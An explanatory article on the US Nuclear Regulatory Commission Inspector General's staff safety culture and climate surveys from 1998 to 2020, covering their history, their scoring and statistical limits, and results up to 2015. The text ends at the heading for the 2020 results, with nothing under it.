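# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's surveys of its own staff on safety culture and climate

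## What is the NRC's staff survey, and why does an inspector general run it?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants and materials in the United States. It also judges the plants' safety culture, which is roughly whether the people who run them put safety first when it conflicts with cost or schedule. The Safety Culture and Climate Survey assesses the NRC's own workforce in a similar way. It is a voluntary questionnaire for all staff, from clerical workers to senior managers, about their work, their bosses and how freely they can raise concerns. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) commissions it from an outside survey firm and publishes the results. Seven rounds are on record, the first in 1998 and the latest in 2020. Scores rose over the early rounds but had fallen sharply by the last.

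### The agency and its inspector general

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Annual Plan Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the agency oversees 94 commercial power reactors at 54 sites in 28 states, 71 storage installations for spent fuel, 30 research and test reactors, three fuel cycle facilities and about 2,150 licences to use radioactive materials. Thirty-nine states regulate about 15,800 other materials licences under agreements with the NRC. The agency has its headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and four regional offices, and some of its inspectors, called resident inspectors, are based at the plants. For fiscal year 2025 it requested a budget of about $995 million and just under 2,900 full-time posts. A chairman and fellow commissioners lead the agency, and under them an Executive Director for Operations manages most of the staff.

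The OIG is outside that line of management. It was established on April 15, 1989, under amendments Congress made to the Inspector General Act in 1988, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Annual Plan Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It audits the agency's programmes, investigates alleged misconduct by NRC staff, and looks into cases where NRC management may have failed to deal properly with a health or safety matter. It must keep both the NRC Chairman and Congress informed of the problems it finds, and it reports to Congress twice a year.

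The OIG is independent of the managers it examines, but this does not give it power over them. It makes recommendations, and an office that disagrees can give its reasons and propose an alternative. If they reach an impasse, the OIG may ask the Chairman to step in. The OIG also asks commissioners, managers and staff for their views when it draws up its annual plan. When NRC staff set up their own task force on internal safety culture, they kept in touch with the OIG about the timing of the next survey, though a paper by the NRC (2009) described the two bodies as "separate and independent organizations".

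That position suits a survey in which employees rate their own managers. If the Executive Director's office ran it, engineers who felt ignored by management would have to say so to management, and the people being criticized would hold the raw answers. NRC managers can use the results to draw up action plans, and the OIG has its own uses for them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) describes the OIG's plans to use the results in the risk assessments that help it choose audits, and in its yearly statement of the most serious management challenges facing the agency.

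### What the survey means by culture and climate

The NRC and the survey contractor together defined safety culture and climate. Safety culture is the "complex sum" of an organisation's mission, characteristics and policies and of its members' thoughts and actions, which together establish nuclear safety and security as overriding priorities. Climate is the current work environment, which can affect the culture. For example, a reorganisation or an unpopular new director can worsen the climate within weeks, while a habit of stopping work whenever a reading looks wrong is part of the culture and may well outlast several directors. A questionnaire comes closest to measuring the climate, because people answer based on conditions that month, and any conclusions about the culture have to be inferred from their answers.

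A footnote to the definition states that it is not the NRC's current official definition of safety culture. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (OIG) and its contractor kept the older wording so that they could compare new results with earlier ones. The OIG's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) has the same footnote. Keeping the wording is reasonable for tracking change over time, but it means that the scores do not establish whether the NRC meets its current definition. The NRC's mission, which is part of the older definition, has also changed. The OIG's plan for fiscal year 2025 described the mission as regulation that gives reasonable assurance of adequate protection. A year later, the OIG described it as protecting the public and "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technologies, through efficient and reliable licensing.

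The definition is also so wide that the 1998 questionnaire could cover stress and computer support, and the 2020 one training, workload and how well the agency recruits. Much of the survey would look familiar to an employee of any large organisation. Results may therefore fall because staff are unhappy with their prospects or managers, even if they do not think reactors have become less safe.

### How an NRC employee disagrees

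One group of questions is unique to the NRC and covers what employees can do when they think the agency is getting a technical or safety matter wrong. These questions make sense only if you know something about the procedures open to employees, which a hypothetical case can illustrate.

An inspector learns that a backup cooling pump at a plant has failed two tests in a year. She considers this a serious weakness, but the draft inspection report calls it minor. She can argue the point with her branch chief, and many disagreements presumably end there. Hers does not, so she uses the non-concurrence process, the formal procedure for employees to record disagreement with a document that is not yet final. She declines to agree to the draft and writes down her reasons while her colleagues can still change the text.

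Suppose they leave it alone and the report goes out. "Minor" is now the agency's position, and she can no longer use non-concurrence because there is no draft to object to. She can instead submit a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), which is the formal way to contest an established agency decision or position. The merits of her argument are the same, but she must now persuade the agency to revise a conclusion it has already reached, rather than influence one it is still forming.

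Employees also have informal routes. Under the open door policy, they can take a concern to senior management or a commissioner without going through each layer of supervision. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2006), which reports the 2005 round, also lists an Employee Concerns Program among the subjects of its questions.

Any of these steps can put the inspector in conflict with people who have a say in her career. The survey therefore asks staff whether they are satisfied with the DPO program and whether they believe they could submit a DPO without being harmed. Many have not believed they could. Handling differing views also takes up the agency's time, which has drawn criticism. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a US think tank that promotes advanced reactors, wants the NRC to match its response to the safety significance of a dispute,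 so that dissent is heard without consuming disproportionate resources.

### Why the survey began

For the first round, the OIG hired International Survey Research (ISR), a Chicago firm that ran employee surveys and kept a database of answers from other organisations. ISR began interviews at the NRC on October 23, 1997, and in about three weeks spoke to 173 people at headquarters and two regional offices, including the Chairman and two other commissioners. ISR then drafted a questionnaire, tested it on a cross-section of employees, and opened it to the whole workforce from February 27 to March 31, 1998. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Safety Culture & Climate Survey* (1998) divides the detailed results into 63 numbered volumes by office, region, grade and type of job. Four of the volumes contain no results because too few people in those groups replied.

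The OIG's reasons for starting the survey are not entirely clear. The summary published at the time, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Organizational Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (1998), describes the method and findings but gives no reason for commissioning the work. The only explicit reason on record comes from the NRC's internal safety culture task force, which wrote in 2009 that the OIG had begun the series in 1997 "as a means to identify where additional organizational improvements could be made". That reason could apply to almost any staff survey, and the task force gave it more than a decade after the series began.

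The 1998 summary is more useful on the state of the agency. ISR compared the NRC's scores with those of "transition companies", a benchmark group of firms going through a takeover, a downsizing, deregulation or a disaster such as an airline crash. It chose this group because the NRC was facing significant changes. In interviews, employees described growing workloads, falling staff numbers and shrinking budgets, and worried that retirements would leave the agency short of technical skill. Many did not know how their jobs would be affected by "risk-informed" regulation, which uses estimates of accident risk to decide where rules and inspections matter most. Interviewees also described a growing fear of making mistakes and a "shoot-the-messenger" reaction to people who reported problems.

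ISR collected these complaints after the OIG had hired it, so they are evidence only of what sort of agency the OIG was dealing with, not of why it commissioned the survey. The inspector general may have heard the same complaints earlier and acted on them, but that is a guess.

Later rounds had clearer aims. In a memorandum at the front of *OIG 2002 Survey of NRC's Safety Culture and Climate* (2002), the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) wrote that it wanted to measure the agency's culture and climate and compare the results with those of 1998 and with government and national benchmarks. By 2015 it also wanted to find out which attitudes best predict employees' engagement with their work and their views on safety.

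### Seven rounds and one line of contractors

The table lists the seven survey rounds by the year in which employees filled in the questionnaire. The report often came out the following year.

| Round | OIG report | Contractor | Employees invited | Surveys returned | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | OIG-97A-16, June 1998 | International Survey Research | 3,013 | 1,696 | 56% |
| 2002 | OIG-03-A-03, December 2002 | International Survey Research | 2,868 | 1,525 | 53% |
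| 2005 | OIG-06-A-08, February 2006 | International Survey Research | 3,206 | 2,269 | 71% |
| 2009 | September 2009 | Towers Perrin-ISR | 3,935 | 3,404 | 87% |
| 2012 | OIG-13-A-15, March 2013 | Towers Watson | 3,755 | 2,981 | 79% |
| 2015 | OIG-16-A-13, April 2016 | Willis Towers Watson | 3,670 | 2,561 | 70% |
| 2020 | July 2020 | Willis Towers Watson | 2,802 | 2,132 | 76% |

Two of these figures differ from the published ones. For 2012, the participation chart in the 2020 report lists 3,981 surveys returned, more than the 3,755 employees the OIG invited. The first digit is almost certainly a misprint, because the 79 per cent in the same chart fits 2,981. For 2005, ISR originally gave the rate as 70 per cent, but 2,269 out of 3,206 is 70.8 per cent, and the later report lists 71. The number of the first report, taken from a list of 1998 reports by the NRC Office of the Inspector General,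 begins with "97", which fits the task force's dating of the project to 1997.

Response rates affect comparisons between early and late rounds. In both 1998 and 2002, more than 1,300 employees, close to half the workforce, did not reply, and nobody knows whether they were happier or unhappier than those who did. In 2009, 531 did not reply. The NRC called that year's response rate unprecedented and said it exceeded the 80 per cent average of high-performance companies. The 2020 rate of 76 per cent was well above those of the early rounds but slightly below the 80 per cent that the contractor then reported as its worldwide rate.

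The number of people invited to take the survey has also risen and fallen with the prospects for new reactors. It peaked in 2009, during what the industry called the nuclear renaissance, when the NRC was hiring for an expected wave of new reactors. The 2011 accident in Japan then slowed plans for new construction, and nuclear power also faced competition from natural gas. By 2020 the OIG was inviting over a quarter fewer people than in 2009. The OIG, which commissions the survey, also invites its own employees, 43 of whom answered in 2005.

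The four company names in the table belong to a single line of firms. ISR ran the first three rounds. Towers Perrin, a consultancy, acquired it in 2007, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2009) came from "Towers Perrin-ISR". A merger then produced Towers Watson, the contractor for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013). Employees finished the 2015 questionnaire on December 31, days before Towers Watson merged with Willis to become Willis Towers Watson in January 2016, so the report on it bears the new name. Each firm could draw on its predecessor's questions and benchmarks, which helps comparison, but the OIG has never had an unrelated firm repeat the survey.

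### Legal basis, and the years since 2020

The OIG probably runs the survey by choice, under its general authority to audit and evaluate the NRC, since no known law requires it. The OIG's annual plans for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 each include an appendix of audits required by statute, and the survey is in neither. Both appendices cover only improper payments, information security, the agency's financial statements, and audits by the Defense Contract Audit Agency. ISR's report on the 2005 survey discussed what should happen if the NRC decided to hold another, which suggests that the survey was optional. The irregular gaps between surveys, from about three years to a little over four, also suggest this. The evidence is not conclusive, because a statute that applied only every few years might not appear in either annual plan.

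Because the OIG runs the survey by choice, it can lapse without any change in the law. There is no known report of a round after February 2020, and no known plan for one. The survey is not among the 13 discretionary audits and evaluations in the OIG's 2025 plan or the ten in its 2026 plan, though the 2026 list includes incentives for recruitment and retention. The OIG named "recruiting and retaining a skilled workforce", which the survey has regularly asked staff about, as one of nine management challenges for 2025, but it is not a separate item among the five for 2026.

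If no round has been held in the meantime, the current gap of more than six years is the longest in the series. This does not mean the survey has been abolished. The two plans cover only October 2024 to September 2026, the NRC Office of the Inspector General calls its audit plan a "living" document that it may revise during the year, and there is no known announcement that the survey has ended.

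## How is the survey made and scored, and what can its figures show?

For each round, the contractor interviews some employees, writes a questionnaire, sends it to the whole permanent workforce and turns the answers into percentages. It then compares these with results from other organisations and earlier rounds. The results are a fair record of what respondents thought. They are weaker evidence of what the whole workforce thought, and even weaker evidence of why people held those views.

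### From interviews to questions

Before the 2015 survey, the contractor held 26 interviews and nine focus groups in about three weeks, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The contractor chose topics for these conversations from both the previous survey's results and the agency's current initiatives, then used the conversations to decide which survey subjects to add or drop. Many employees that autumn brought up Project AIM, an effort to forecast and plan for the agency's workload five years ahead. The questionnaire then included Project AIM among the concerns employees could report.

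Interviews and focus groups can turn up a subject the contractor had not thought of, but they cannot show how many people care about it. They have also become much rarer. The *2009 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2009) reports that 204 people took part that year. In 2012 the number was 116. Before the 2020 round there were only 13 interviews and four focus groups (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). The focus groups have also covered only two of the four regions at a time, Regions II and III in 2009 and 2015, and Regions I and IV in 2012 and 2020. A grievance found only in Region II in late 2019 was therefore less likely to become a survey question.

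Some of the questionnaire's items come from the contractor's database, with wording it has used at many other organisations. The contractor writes the rest for the NRC, on matters such as the DPO program. It recommends additions and deletions, and the OIG's survey team approves the result. In 2009, 2012 and 2015 the contractor then tried a draft on a cross-section of employees, which can catch confusing questions before thousands of people answer them. The 2020 report describes how the contractor developed the questionnaire but does not mention a trial.

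The contractor has used correlations between answers to shorten the survey, because if people who agree with one item nearly always agree with another, the second adds little. Deciding what to delete also takes judgement, which can become outdated. According to the 2009 report, some items were removed because concepts such as "risk-based methodologies" were now mature and ran through all the agency's rules. Ten years later, focus groups were worried about a "Risk Informed Initiative" and its new guidance on safety reviews, and the contractor added the initiative to the 2020 questionnaire. The surveys in between may have collected little information on a subject that staff came to care about again.

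The questionnaire was open for about six weeks in 2015 and just over three weeks in 2020. A response counts as valid if the person answers at least one question about themselves, such as their office or grade, and at least one opinion question. The 2,561 people counted as completing the 2015 survey could therefore include some who answered only two questions.

### From answers to scores

For most items an employee chooses "agree", "tend to agree", "?" (don't know or no opinion), "tend to disagree" or "disagree". The contractor adds the first two answers to get the favourable score and the last two to get the unfavourable score, and reverses this for negatively worded items. One such item in 2012 was "The amount of stress I experience in my job seriously reduces my effectiveness". In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's report on that round, 61 per cent of responses to it were favourable,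 meaning that these employees disagreed, 28 per cent were unfavourable and 11 per cent were "?".

The "?" is easy to overlook because the reports usually quote only the favourable score. In 2015, for example, 31 per cent gave a favourable answer to the statement that the DPO program has no negative effect on an employee's career. The other 69 per cent includes everyone who chose "?", so it does not show how many thought the program harmed careers. An accounts clerk who has never met anyone who filed a DPO has good reason to choose "?". The 2015 report notes that many administrative and security staff chose it, and suggests that these groups may not use the program.

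*Fission Stories #194*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, reports that a much smaller share of NRC staff, nearly one-fifth, expect negative repercussions from using the DPO program. That figure may come from another round or a differently worded question, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from the 69 per cent. The gap does suggest that many staff did not know whether they would face repercussions. But an engineer who cannot tell whether a DPO would hurt her career may be as reluctant to file one as a colleague who is sure that it would.

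The contractor then sorts the items into categories, such as Training or Supervision, and averages the favourable scores in each. The average can hide large differences between items. In 2012 the Engagement category had ten items, with favourable scores ranging from 61 per cent for the stress item to 92 per cent for belief in the organisation's goals. The published category score was their simple average, 78 per cent.

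Changes in a category's score can mislead in the same way. Eight of those ten items also had a score from 2009, and on average they fell by just over five points, which the 2012 report gives as a five-point drop in engagement. But one of the eight was about whether people were seriously considering leaving to retire, and its score fell by 16 points. The other seven fell by less than four points on average. An agency's engagement score could therefore fall because its workforce is ageing, even if nobody likes their job less.

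### What the norms compare

A favourable score is hard to interpret on its own because people everywhere tend to give some subjects low marks. The contractor warns against reading category scores without a benchmark and supplies its own, called norms, which are average scores on the same items from employees elsewhere.

The US national norm covers a broad range of industries and every level of staff, from hourly workers to executives. It was based on about 160,000 cases in 2015 and 148,000 in 2020. The research and development norm covers people in that kind of work and is weighted using government labour statistics. It is a closer match to the NRC, which employs many engineers and scientists, but it was based on fewer cases, about 23,000 in 2015 and 12,000 in 2020.

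The high-performing companies norm is more demanding. The contractor builds it from its own client studies, including only companies with both very strong financial results and top-quartile scores on employee opinion. Because employees at these companies are unusually content, an agency can fall below the norm and still be a better place to work than most. The financial test also has no obvious equivalent for a regulator. The contractor introduced this norm in 2009 and used it again in 2012 and 2015, but the 2020 report compares the NRC only with the other two norms.

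None of the three groups is made up of safety regulators, and none provides a comparison for questions that only the NRC asks. We could judge whether 62 per cent is a high or low share of staff willing to use the DPO program only if another organisation had such a program and asked its employees the same question. In 2012 the categories with no national norm included DPO/Non-Concurrence, Elevating Concerns, and Open, Collaborative Working Environment, which bear most directly on whether an engineer will speak up. The NRC's results in these categories can be compared only with its own past results, so the surveys cannot establish whether its staff are more or less afraid to dissent than staff at, say, an aviation regulator.

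The NRC's own score for a category can differ from chart to chart, because the contractor can compare only the items that have a norm. In 2012, Communication scored 75 per cent across all its items but 90 per cent on the items with a national norm. The chart shows the NRC six points above the norm, so the norm was about 84 per cent. Subtracting the six points from the overall score of 75 would wrongly give a norm of 69 per cent.

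### Testing a seven-point fall

The reports put an asterisk beside any difference that is statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. In 2015, for example, 62 per cent of respondents thought they would be willing to use the DPO program in appropriate circumstances, seven points below the 2012 figure, which was therefore 69 per cent.

The contractor does not print its formula, but a standard test compares the gap with its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance if the respondents were random samples from a much larger population. With 2,981 respondents in 2012 and 2,561 in 2015, and on the assumption that all of them answered the item, the calculation is:

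√(0.69 × 0.31 / 2,981 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 2,561) ≈ 0.0128, or about 1.3 percentage points

The seven-point gap is about 5.5 times its standard error. The usual cut-off for significance at the 95 per cent level is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points with this many respondents. That roughly fits the 2015 report, which marks rises of only three points in two categories as significant.

A gap is significant if, were there no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big less than 5 percent of the time. The same report loosely explains this as being "95 percent sure" that a finding is not due to random chance, but a significant result does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the gap is real. It also does not show whether the gap matters or what caused it.

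Testing the NRC's results this way is also odd for a more basic reason, which is that the contractor invites every employee instead of drawing a random sample. If all 3,670 employees had answered in 2015, there would have been no sampling error, and the 62 per cent would have been the share of all employees who gave that answer in those weeks. The test could still help show whether a change is larger than the variation caused by people's moods and how they happen to read an item. A change of seven points across 2,561 people almost certainly is. But the simple formula assumes that the two groups are independent, and many of the same employees presumably answered in both rounds. The test also does not account for people who did not reply, and they are a bigger problem here than sampling error.

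An isolated asterisk is weak evidence of change. The 2015 survey had 127 items, and if all of them could be compared with 2012 and nothing had changed, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would still flag about six. The fall in willingness is more convincing because four other items about the DPO program also fell, by between four and ten points.

The lack of an asterisk can mislead as well. In 2012, the 123 resident inspectors who took part scored seven points below the agency as a whole on Management, Development and Performance Management, but the contractor found none of these gaps statistically significant. A seven-point difference is a firm result for the whole workforce but inconclusive for a group of 123. It is still large enough that an inspector's manager would be unwise to ignore it.

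### The people who did not reply

In 2015, 1,109 employees did not return the questionnaire. There are limits to how much difference their answers could have made.

Of the 2,561 people who replied, 62 per cent, or about 1,588, said that they would be willing to use the DPO program. That count is again correct only if every respondent answered the item, which the loose rule for a valid return does not guarantee. The share in the whole workforce could be anywhere from 43 per cent (1,588 of 3,670), if none of the non-respondents were willing, to 73 per cent (2,697 of 3,670), if all of them were. The range is 30 points wide because 30 per cent of employees did not reply, and a lower response rate would make it wider. Rounding and skipped items would widen it a little more.

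The same calculation for 2012 gives a range of 55 to 75 per cent. Because the two ranges overlap, the replies alone do not prove that willingness fell in the workforce as a whole, despite the very large test statistic. However, if the 2012 non-respondents had the same views as the respondents, the true figure that year was 69 per cent. For it still to be 69 per cent in 2015, about 85 per cent of that year's non-respondents would have had to be willing, against 62 per cent of respondents. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

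It is hard to guess how the missing answers affect the published scores. Employees who distrust management may not reply because they doubt that the survey is confidential, which would make the scores too high. Contented employees may not reply because they have nothing to complain about, which would make the scores too low. A busy inspector may simply not get round to it. Comparing respondents with all staff by grade, office and length of service would help to show the effect, as would following up a small sample of the people who did not reply. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004), a consultancy's study after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, has an appendix of "response bias tests". The NRC reports for 2012 and 2015 include no such tests.

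The contractor is more confident, and in every report from 2009 to 2020 it describes the return rate as enough, or more than enough, for a "reliable and valid measure" of employees' current attitudes. It has some grounds for this. Response rates of 70 per cent and above are good for a voluntary survey. Many of the questions have long been used elsewhere, interviews with staff helped shape the others, and the results often match what people said in the focus groups.

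A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A high return rate does not make a survey valid, because every employee could answer it and it could still measure the wrong thing. The agreement with the focus groups is also weaker support than it looks, because the contractor used those groups to decide what to ask. The claim of validity is reasonable for the current attitudes of the people who replied, which is close to what the contractor says, but not for the safety of the agency's decisions.

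### Key drivers and causes

The contractor also uses key driver analysis to try to work out which attitudes matter most. This is a multiple regression that predicts each respondent's score on an index, such as safety, from the same person's scores on other categories. It weights those categories so that the predictions fit the actual answers as closely as possible.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2015 survey was the first to have a safety index. It combines nine questions about, for instance, the agency's commitment to public safety and how management investigates and resolves safety issues. The model for predicting it was, in effect:

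safety = 0.42 × Empowerment and Respect + 0.31 × Senior Management + 0.24 × Mission and Objectives

The report labels the coefficients "beta weights", which normally means that every score is in standard deviations, a unit for how widely answers spread around their average. If so, an employee who is one standard deviation above average on Empowerment and Respect and average on the other two categories has a predicted safety score 0.42 standard deviations above average. The three categories together account for 76 per cent of the variation in safety scores, and the rest comes from everything the model leaves out, including random noise.

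The table lists the models in the four most recent reports.

| Round | Index | Strongest predictors and their coefficients | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Engagement | Management Leadership .42; Continuous Improvement Commitment .27; Training and Development .20 | 66% |
| 2012 | Engagement | Empowerment .45; NRC Mission and Strategic Plan .27; Training .24 | 74% |
| 2015 | Engagement | Empowerment and Respect .47; Mission and Objectives .29; Training .23 | 75% |
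| 2015 | Safety | Empowerment and Respect .42; Senior Management .31; Mission and Objectives .24 | 76% |
| 2020 | Engagement | Management .31; Empowerment and Respect .30; Training .30 | 67% |
| 2020 | Safety | Management .38; Differing Views Processes .29; NRC Objectives and Strategic Plans .28 | 73% |

The reports treat these predictors as causes. According to the 2015 report, safety at the NRC is "highly affected by" attitudes to empowerment, and the safety score will change if the predictors change. The regression cannot show this, because the predictors and the safety score both come from the same people's answers to the same questionnaire.

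An engineer who has just lost a promotion she thought she deserved may mark down her managers, her training and the agency's attitude to safety all in one sitting, and a colleague in a good mood may mark them all up. Across 2,561 people, that alone would make the categories predict one another, even if none affected the rest. Survey researchers call this common method bias. Staff's views of safety could also affect their views of management, rather than the reverse. An inspector who sees managers bury a safety problem may come to distrust senior management, and the model would then list senior management as a driver of her view of safety.

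The categories also overlap in content. The safety index includes questions about how management deals with safety issues, and opinion of management is one of its main predictors. Empowerment and Respect covers whether employees can raise issues openly, and the 2020 safety index included an item on whether the culture is conducive to raising safety concerns. When people answer such similar questions in similar ways, they raise the 76 per cent figure but show little about what produces safety. Better evidence would have to come from outside the questionnaire. For example, the agency could change how managers handle disagreement in a few offices and see whether, over a year, more problems came to light there than in the unchanged offices.

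Differing Views Processes, the category on DPOs and non-concurrences, was not among the top three predictors of safety in 2015 but came second in 2020. This rise may reflect changes in the survey rather than dissent becoming more important to safety. The contractor had redrawn several categories in the meantime, and the 2020 "Management" category merged two earlier ones. When predictors are closely related, a regression divides their shared association with the outcome among them, and a modest change in the questions can alter how much is assigned to each. The list is a reasonable guide to which topics managers should discuss with staff first, but it does not predict what would happen if they fixed the problems.

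A further difficulty is that the safety and engagement indexes in the 2015 report had a correlation of .784, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. Squaring the correlation shows that the two indexes shared about 61 per cent of their variation. Engagement covers things like pride in the NRC and willingness to recommend it as a place to work. Employees who were happier with the agency tended to rate its safety more highly.

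Nearly two-fifths of the variation in each index is not shared with the other. Some of that is noise from careless or accidental answers, so the underlying attitudes are probably more closely related than the correlation of .784 between the indexes. A drop in the safety index is a good reason to look for a safety problem, but it may only reflect lower morale.

### Comparing one round with another

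The contractor presents comparison across rounds as one of the survey's main advantages. Comparison works well for items whose wording has stayed the same, but less well for categories, because the questionnaire has kept changing. The 2005 survey had 186 items, and each one since has been shorter.

| Round | Items | Categories | Smallest group with its own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 145 | 17 | 20 people |
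| 2012 | 132 | 20 | 20 people |
| 2015 | 127 | 16 | 10 people |
| 2020 | 80 | 13 | 10 people |

When the contractor merges categories, it recalculates the earlier scores to match, as it did in 2020 when it combined "Elevating Concerns" with "Open, Collaborative Working Environment". It also matched old offices to new ones after the agency reorganised. The comparisons it prints are therefore fairer than those a reader could make using the headline scores from two reports.

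Comparing a category's scores across years can mislead, because the questions in it may have changed. The category on differing views scored 59 per cent in 2012, when it was called DPO/Non-Concurrence, and 47 per cent in 2015, as Differing Views Processes, an apparent fall of 12 points. The 2015 report lists the items that were significantly below their benchmarks, and none of those in this category fell by more than ten points from 2012. An average cannot fall further than every item in it, so if the list is complete, the real fall was smaller, and at least some of the 12 points came from a change in which questions the category contains.

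A different problem is that the options changed in the question about worries for the NRC's future, which asked employees to pick their top two from a list of five. The share who picked "NRC Leadership" rose from 28 per cent in 2015 to 46 per cent in 2020. But the 2015 list included Project AIM, which half of respondents chose. In 2020 the Risk Informed Initiative replaced it, and only 18 per cent chose that. People who would have picked Project AIM had to pick something else, which may explain some of the increase for leadership, although scores on other items about management fell.

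Categories with the same name can also cover different subjects in different surveys. The 2020 report calls Organizational Change a new category, but the 2009 survey had one with the same name. The 2009 category was about the future of the industry and how the agency had changed, while the 2020 category is about the pace of changes and how well managers explain them.

The workforce also changes between surveys. The contractor invited 868 fewer people in 2020 than in 2015, and some of those who answered in 2020 had joined since 2015. Because the published results do not track individuals, a score can fall either because people changed their minds or because more contented employees retired, and it may rise if the unhappiest employees resign.

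### Small groups, and the OIG's two roles

The contractor does not give separate results for very small groups, because an employee will probably not criticize her branch chief if he can work out who wrote the answers. It still counts these groups' members in the agency total. The threshold was 20 people in 2009 and 2012 and ten from 2015 on. The reports do not explain the change.

A lower threshold lets more small offices see their own results, but makes those results less private and less precise. In a group of ten, each person's answer accounts for ten percentage points. No threshold protects the privacy of a group whose members all give the same answer. If all ten people in an office give an unfavourable answer about their director, the director knows what each of them thinks. Staff who expect this may soften their answers or skip the optional questions about themselves. The contractor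 notes that the groups do not always add up to the total because not everyone answers those questions.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (OIG) is in an awkward position because it commissions the survey and its own employees also answer it. The charts in its 2012 report include the OIG alongside the other offices, with 51 respondents. It scored 90 per cent on Workload and Support, against 73 for the agency as a whole. Of the 19 categories that had a score from 2009, the OIG improved in 18 and stayed level in the other, while the agency's overall scores mostly fell or did not change.

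There is no evidence that the OIG shaped the survey to improve its own results. It scored below the agency average on DPO/Non-Concurrence, and it may have had an easier few years because it is small and does not license reactors. Its staff also cannot have changed the agency's scores much, since leaving out all 51 would lower the overall Workload and Support score by only about 0.3 points. The arrangement matters more for the OIG's own results, because its staff rate their managers in a survey that those managers commission. The rest of the agency avoids this problem because the OIG is independent of its managers.

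## What did the seven surveys find?

NRC employees rated their agency poorly in 1998, better in 2002 and 2005, and best in 2009. Scores slipped in 2012, and in 2015 some rose while others fell. In 2020, scores fell in every category that the contractor could compare with 2015. Senior managers have tended to rate the agency far higher than the people working under them do.

### The climb from 1998 to 2009

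In the first round, only eight of the 15 categories had a favourable score above 50 per cent. Job Satisfaction scored highest, at 73 per cent. The lowest score, 38 per cent, was for NRC Image, which covers how employees think outsiders regard the agency and whether everyone has to meet the same ethical standards. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency was significantly below the US national norm in seven of 13 comparable categories and above it in one. It was significantly above the "transition companies", the firms in upheaval that ISR thought a fairer match, in nine categories.

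A category called NRC Safety Commitment scored only 44 per cent, but this was an average across very different questions. Eighty-one per cent of respondents thought the agency's commitment to public safety was apparent from day to day, while only 15 per cent thought senior management was using employees' input effectively to improve regulation. About 700 people wrote comments, most often about leadership. One regional employee wanted less emphasis on numerical targets "before we get so good at maintaining numbers we miss safety issues". ISR concluded that the safety culture was "bending but not breaking", and warned that employees might not stay patient with their leaders for much longer.

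By 2002 scores had risen in all 17 comparable categories, significantly in all but one. Opinions of the agency's future improved most, by 18 points, and the share of employees with confidence in senior management's decisions rose from half to 61 per cent. In interviews that spring, employees described a renewed sense of pride and purpose after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some also worried that private industry was gaining influence over the agency.

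The exception was Continuous Improvement Commitment, which covers the agency's commitment to public safety and whether staff feel encouraged to suggest improvements. Its score rose by three points, which was not significant, and was below all three outside benchmarks. Agreement that the commitment to public safety was apparent from day to day fell from 81 to 76 per cent, the only significant fall on any item. Few questions were closer to the survey's subject, and almost everything else improved. The NRC Office of the Inspector General listed employees' views on the commitment to public safety first among the matters for senior management to improve.

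Press coverage made the 2002 results sound worse. Grist, an environmental news site, reported that one-third of NRC workers questioned the agency's commitment to public safety and that nearly half would not be comfortable raising safety concerns. These figures seem to come from subtracting two favourable scores from 100, the 67 per cent for Continuous Improvement Commitment and the 53 per cent who thought it safe to speak up. If so, they include everyone who answered "?" as well as those who answered unfavourably. Grist also reported that most of the figures were better than in 1998.

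The 2005 survey found significant gains in 16 of 18 comparable categories, while Quality Focus and the DPO program barely changed. Communication gained the most, rising 13 points. The share of employees who would recommend the NRC as a good place to work rose from 72 to 86 per cent, ten points above the national norm. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency was significantly above that norm in 12 of 16 categories and significantly below it in none.

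Scores then rose again, significantly in 16 of 17 categories, and peaked in 2009. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that the agency was significantly above the national norm in all 15 comparable categories, and above the high-performing companies in 12 of 14. The table shows the three categories that improved most from 1998 to 2009. The contractor calculated the changes from comparable questions.

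| Category | 1998 to 2002 | 2002 to 2005 | 2002 to 2009 | 1998 to 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC mission and strategic plan | +10 | +11 | +24 | +30 or more |
| NRC Image | +11 | +9 | +23 | +30 or more |
| Management Leadership | +12 | +8 | +20 | +30 or more |

The contractor wrote in both 2005 and 2009 that it rarely saw scores improve so much between surveys. All three categories are about the agency and its leaders, where the 1998 scores were low and had the most room to rise. Job Satisfaction was already at 73 per cent in 1998, so it could not have gained 30 points.

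### A partial retreat in 2012 and 2015

The 2012 survey was the first in which many scores fell. Eight of 19 categories scored significantly lower than in 2009, but all 18 that the contractor could compare with 2005 still scored higher than they had that year.

The results for 2015 were mixed compared with 2012. Scores in eight categories were significantly lower than in 2009, but the agency was still above the national norm in nine of 12. Some opinions of management seem to have improved between 2012 and 2015. The share of employees who thought the NRC as a whole was well managed was 11 points lower in 2020 than in 2015 but only six points lower than in 2012, so it must have risen by about five points from 2012 to 2015. The decline after 2009 was therefore uneven, and someone reading the 2015 results when they came out could reasonably have thought that the agency had settled a little below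 its peak.

### The fall in 2020

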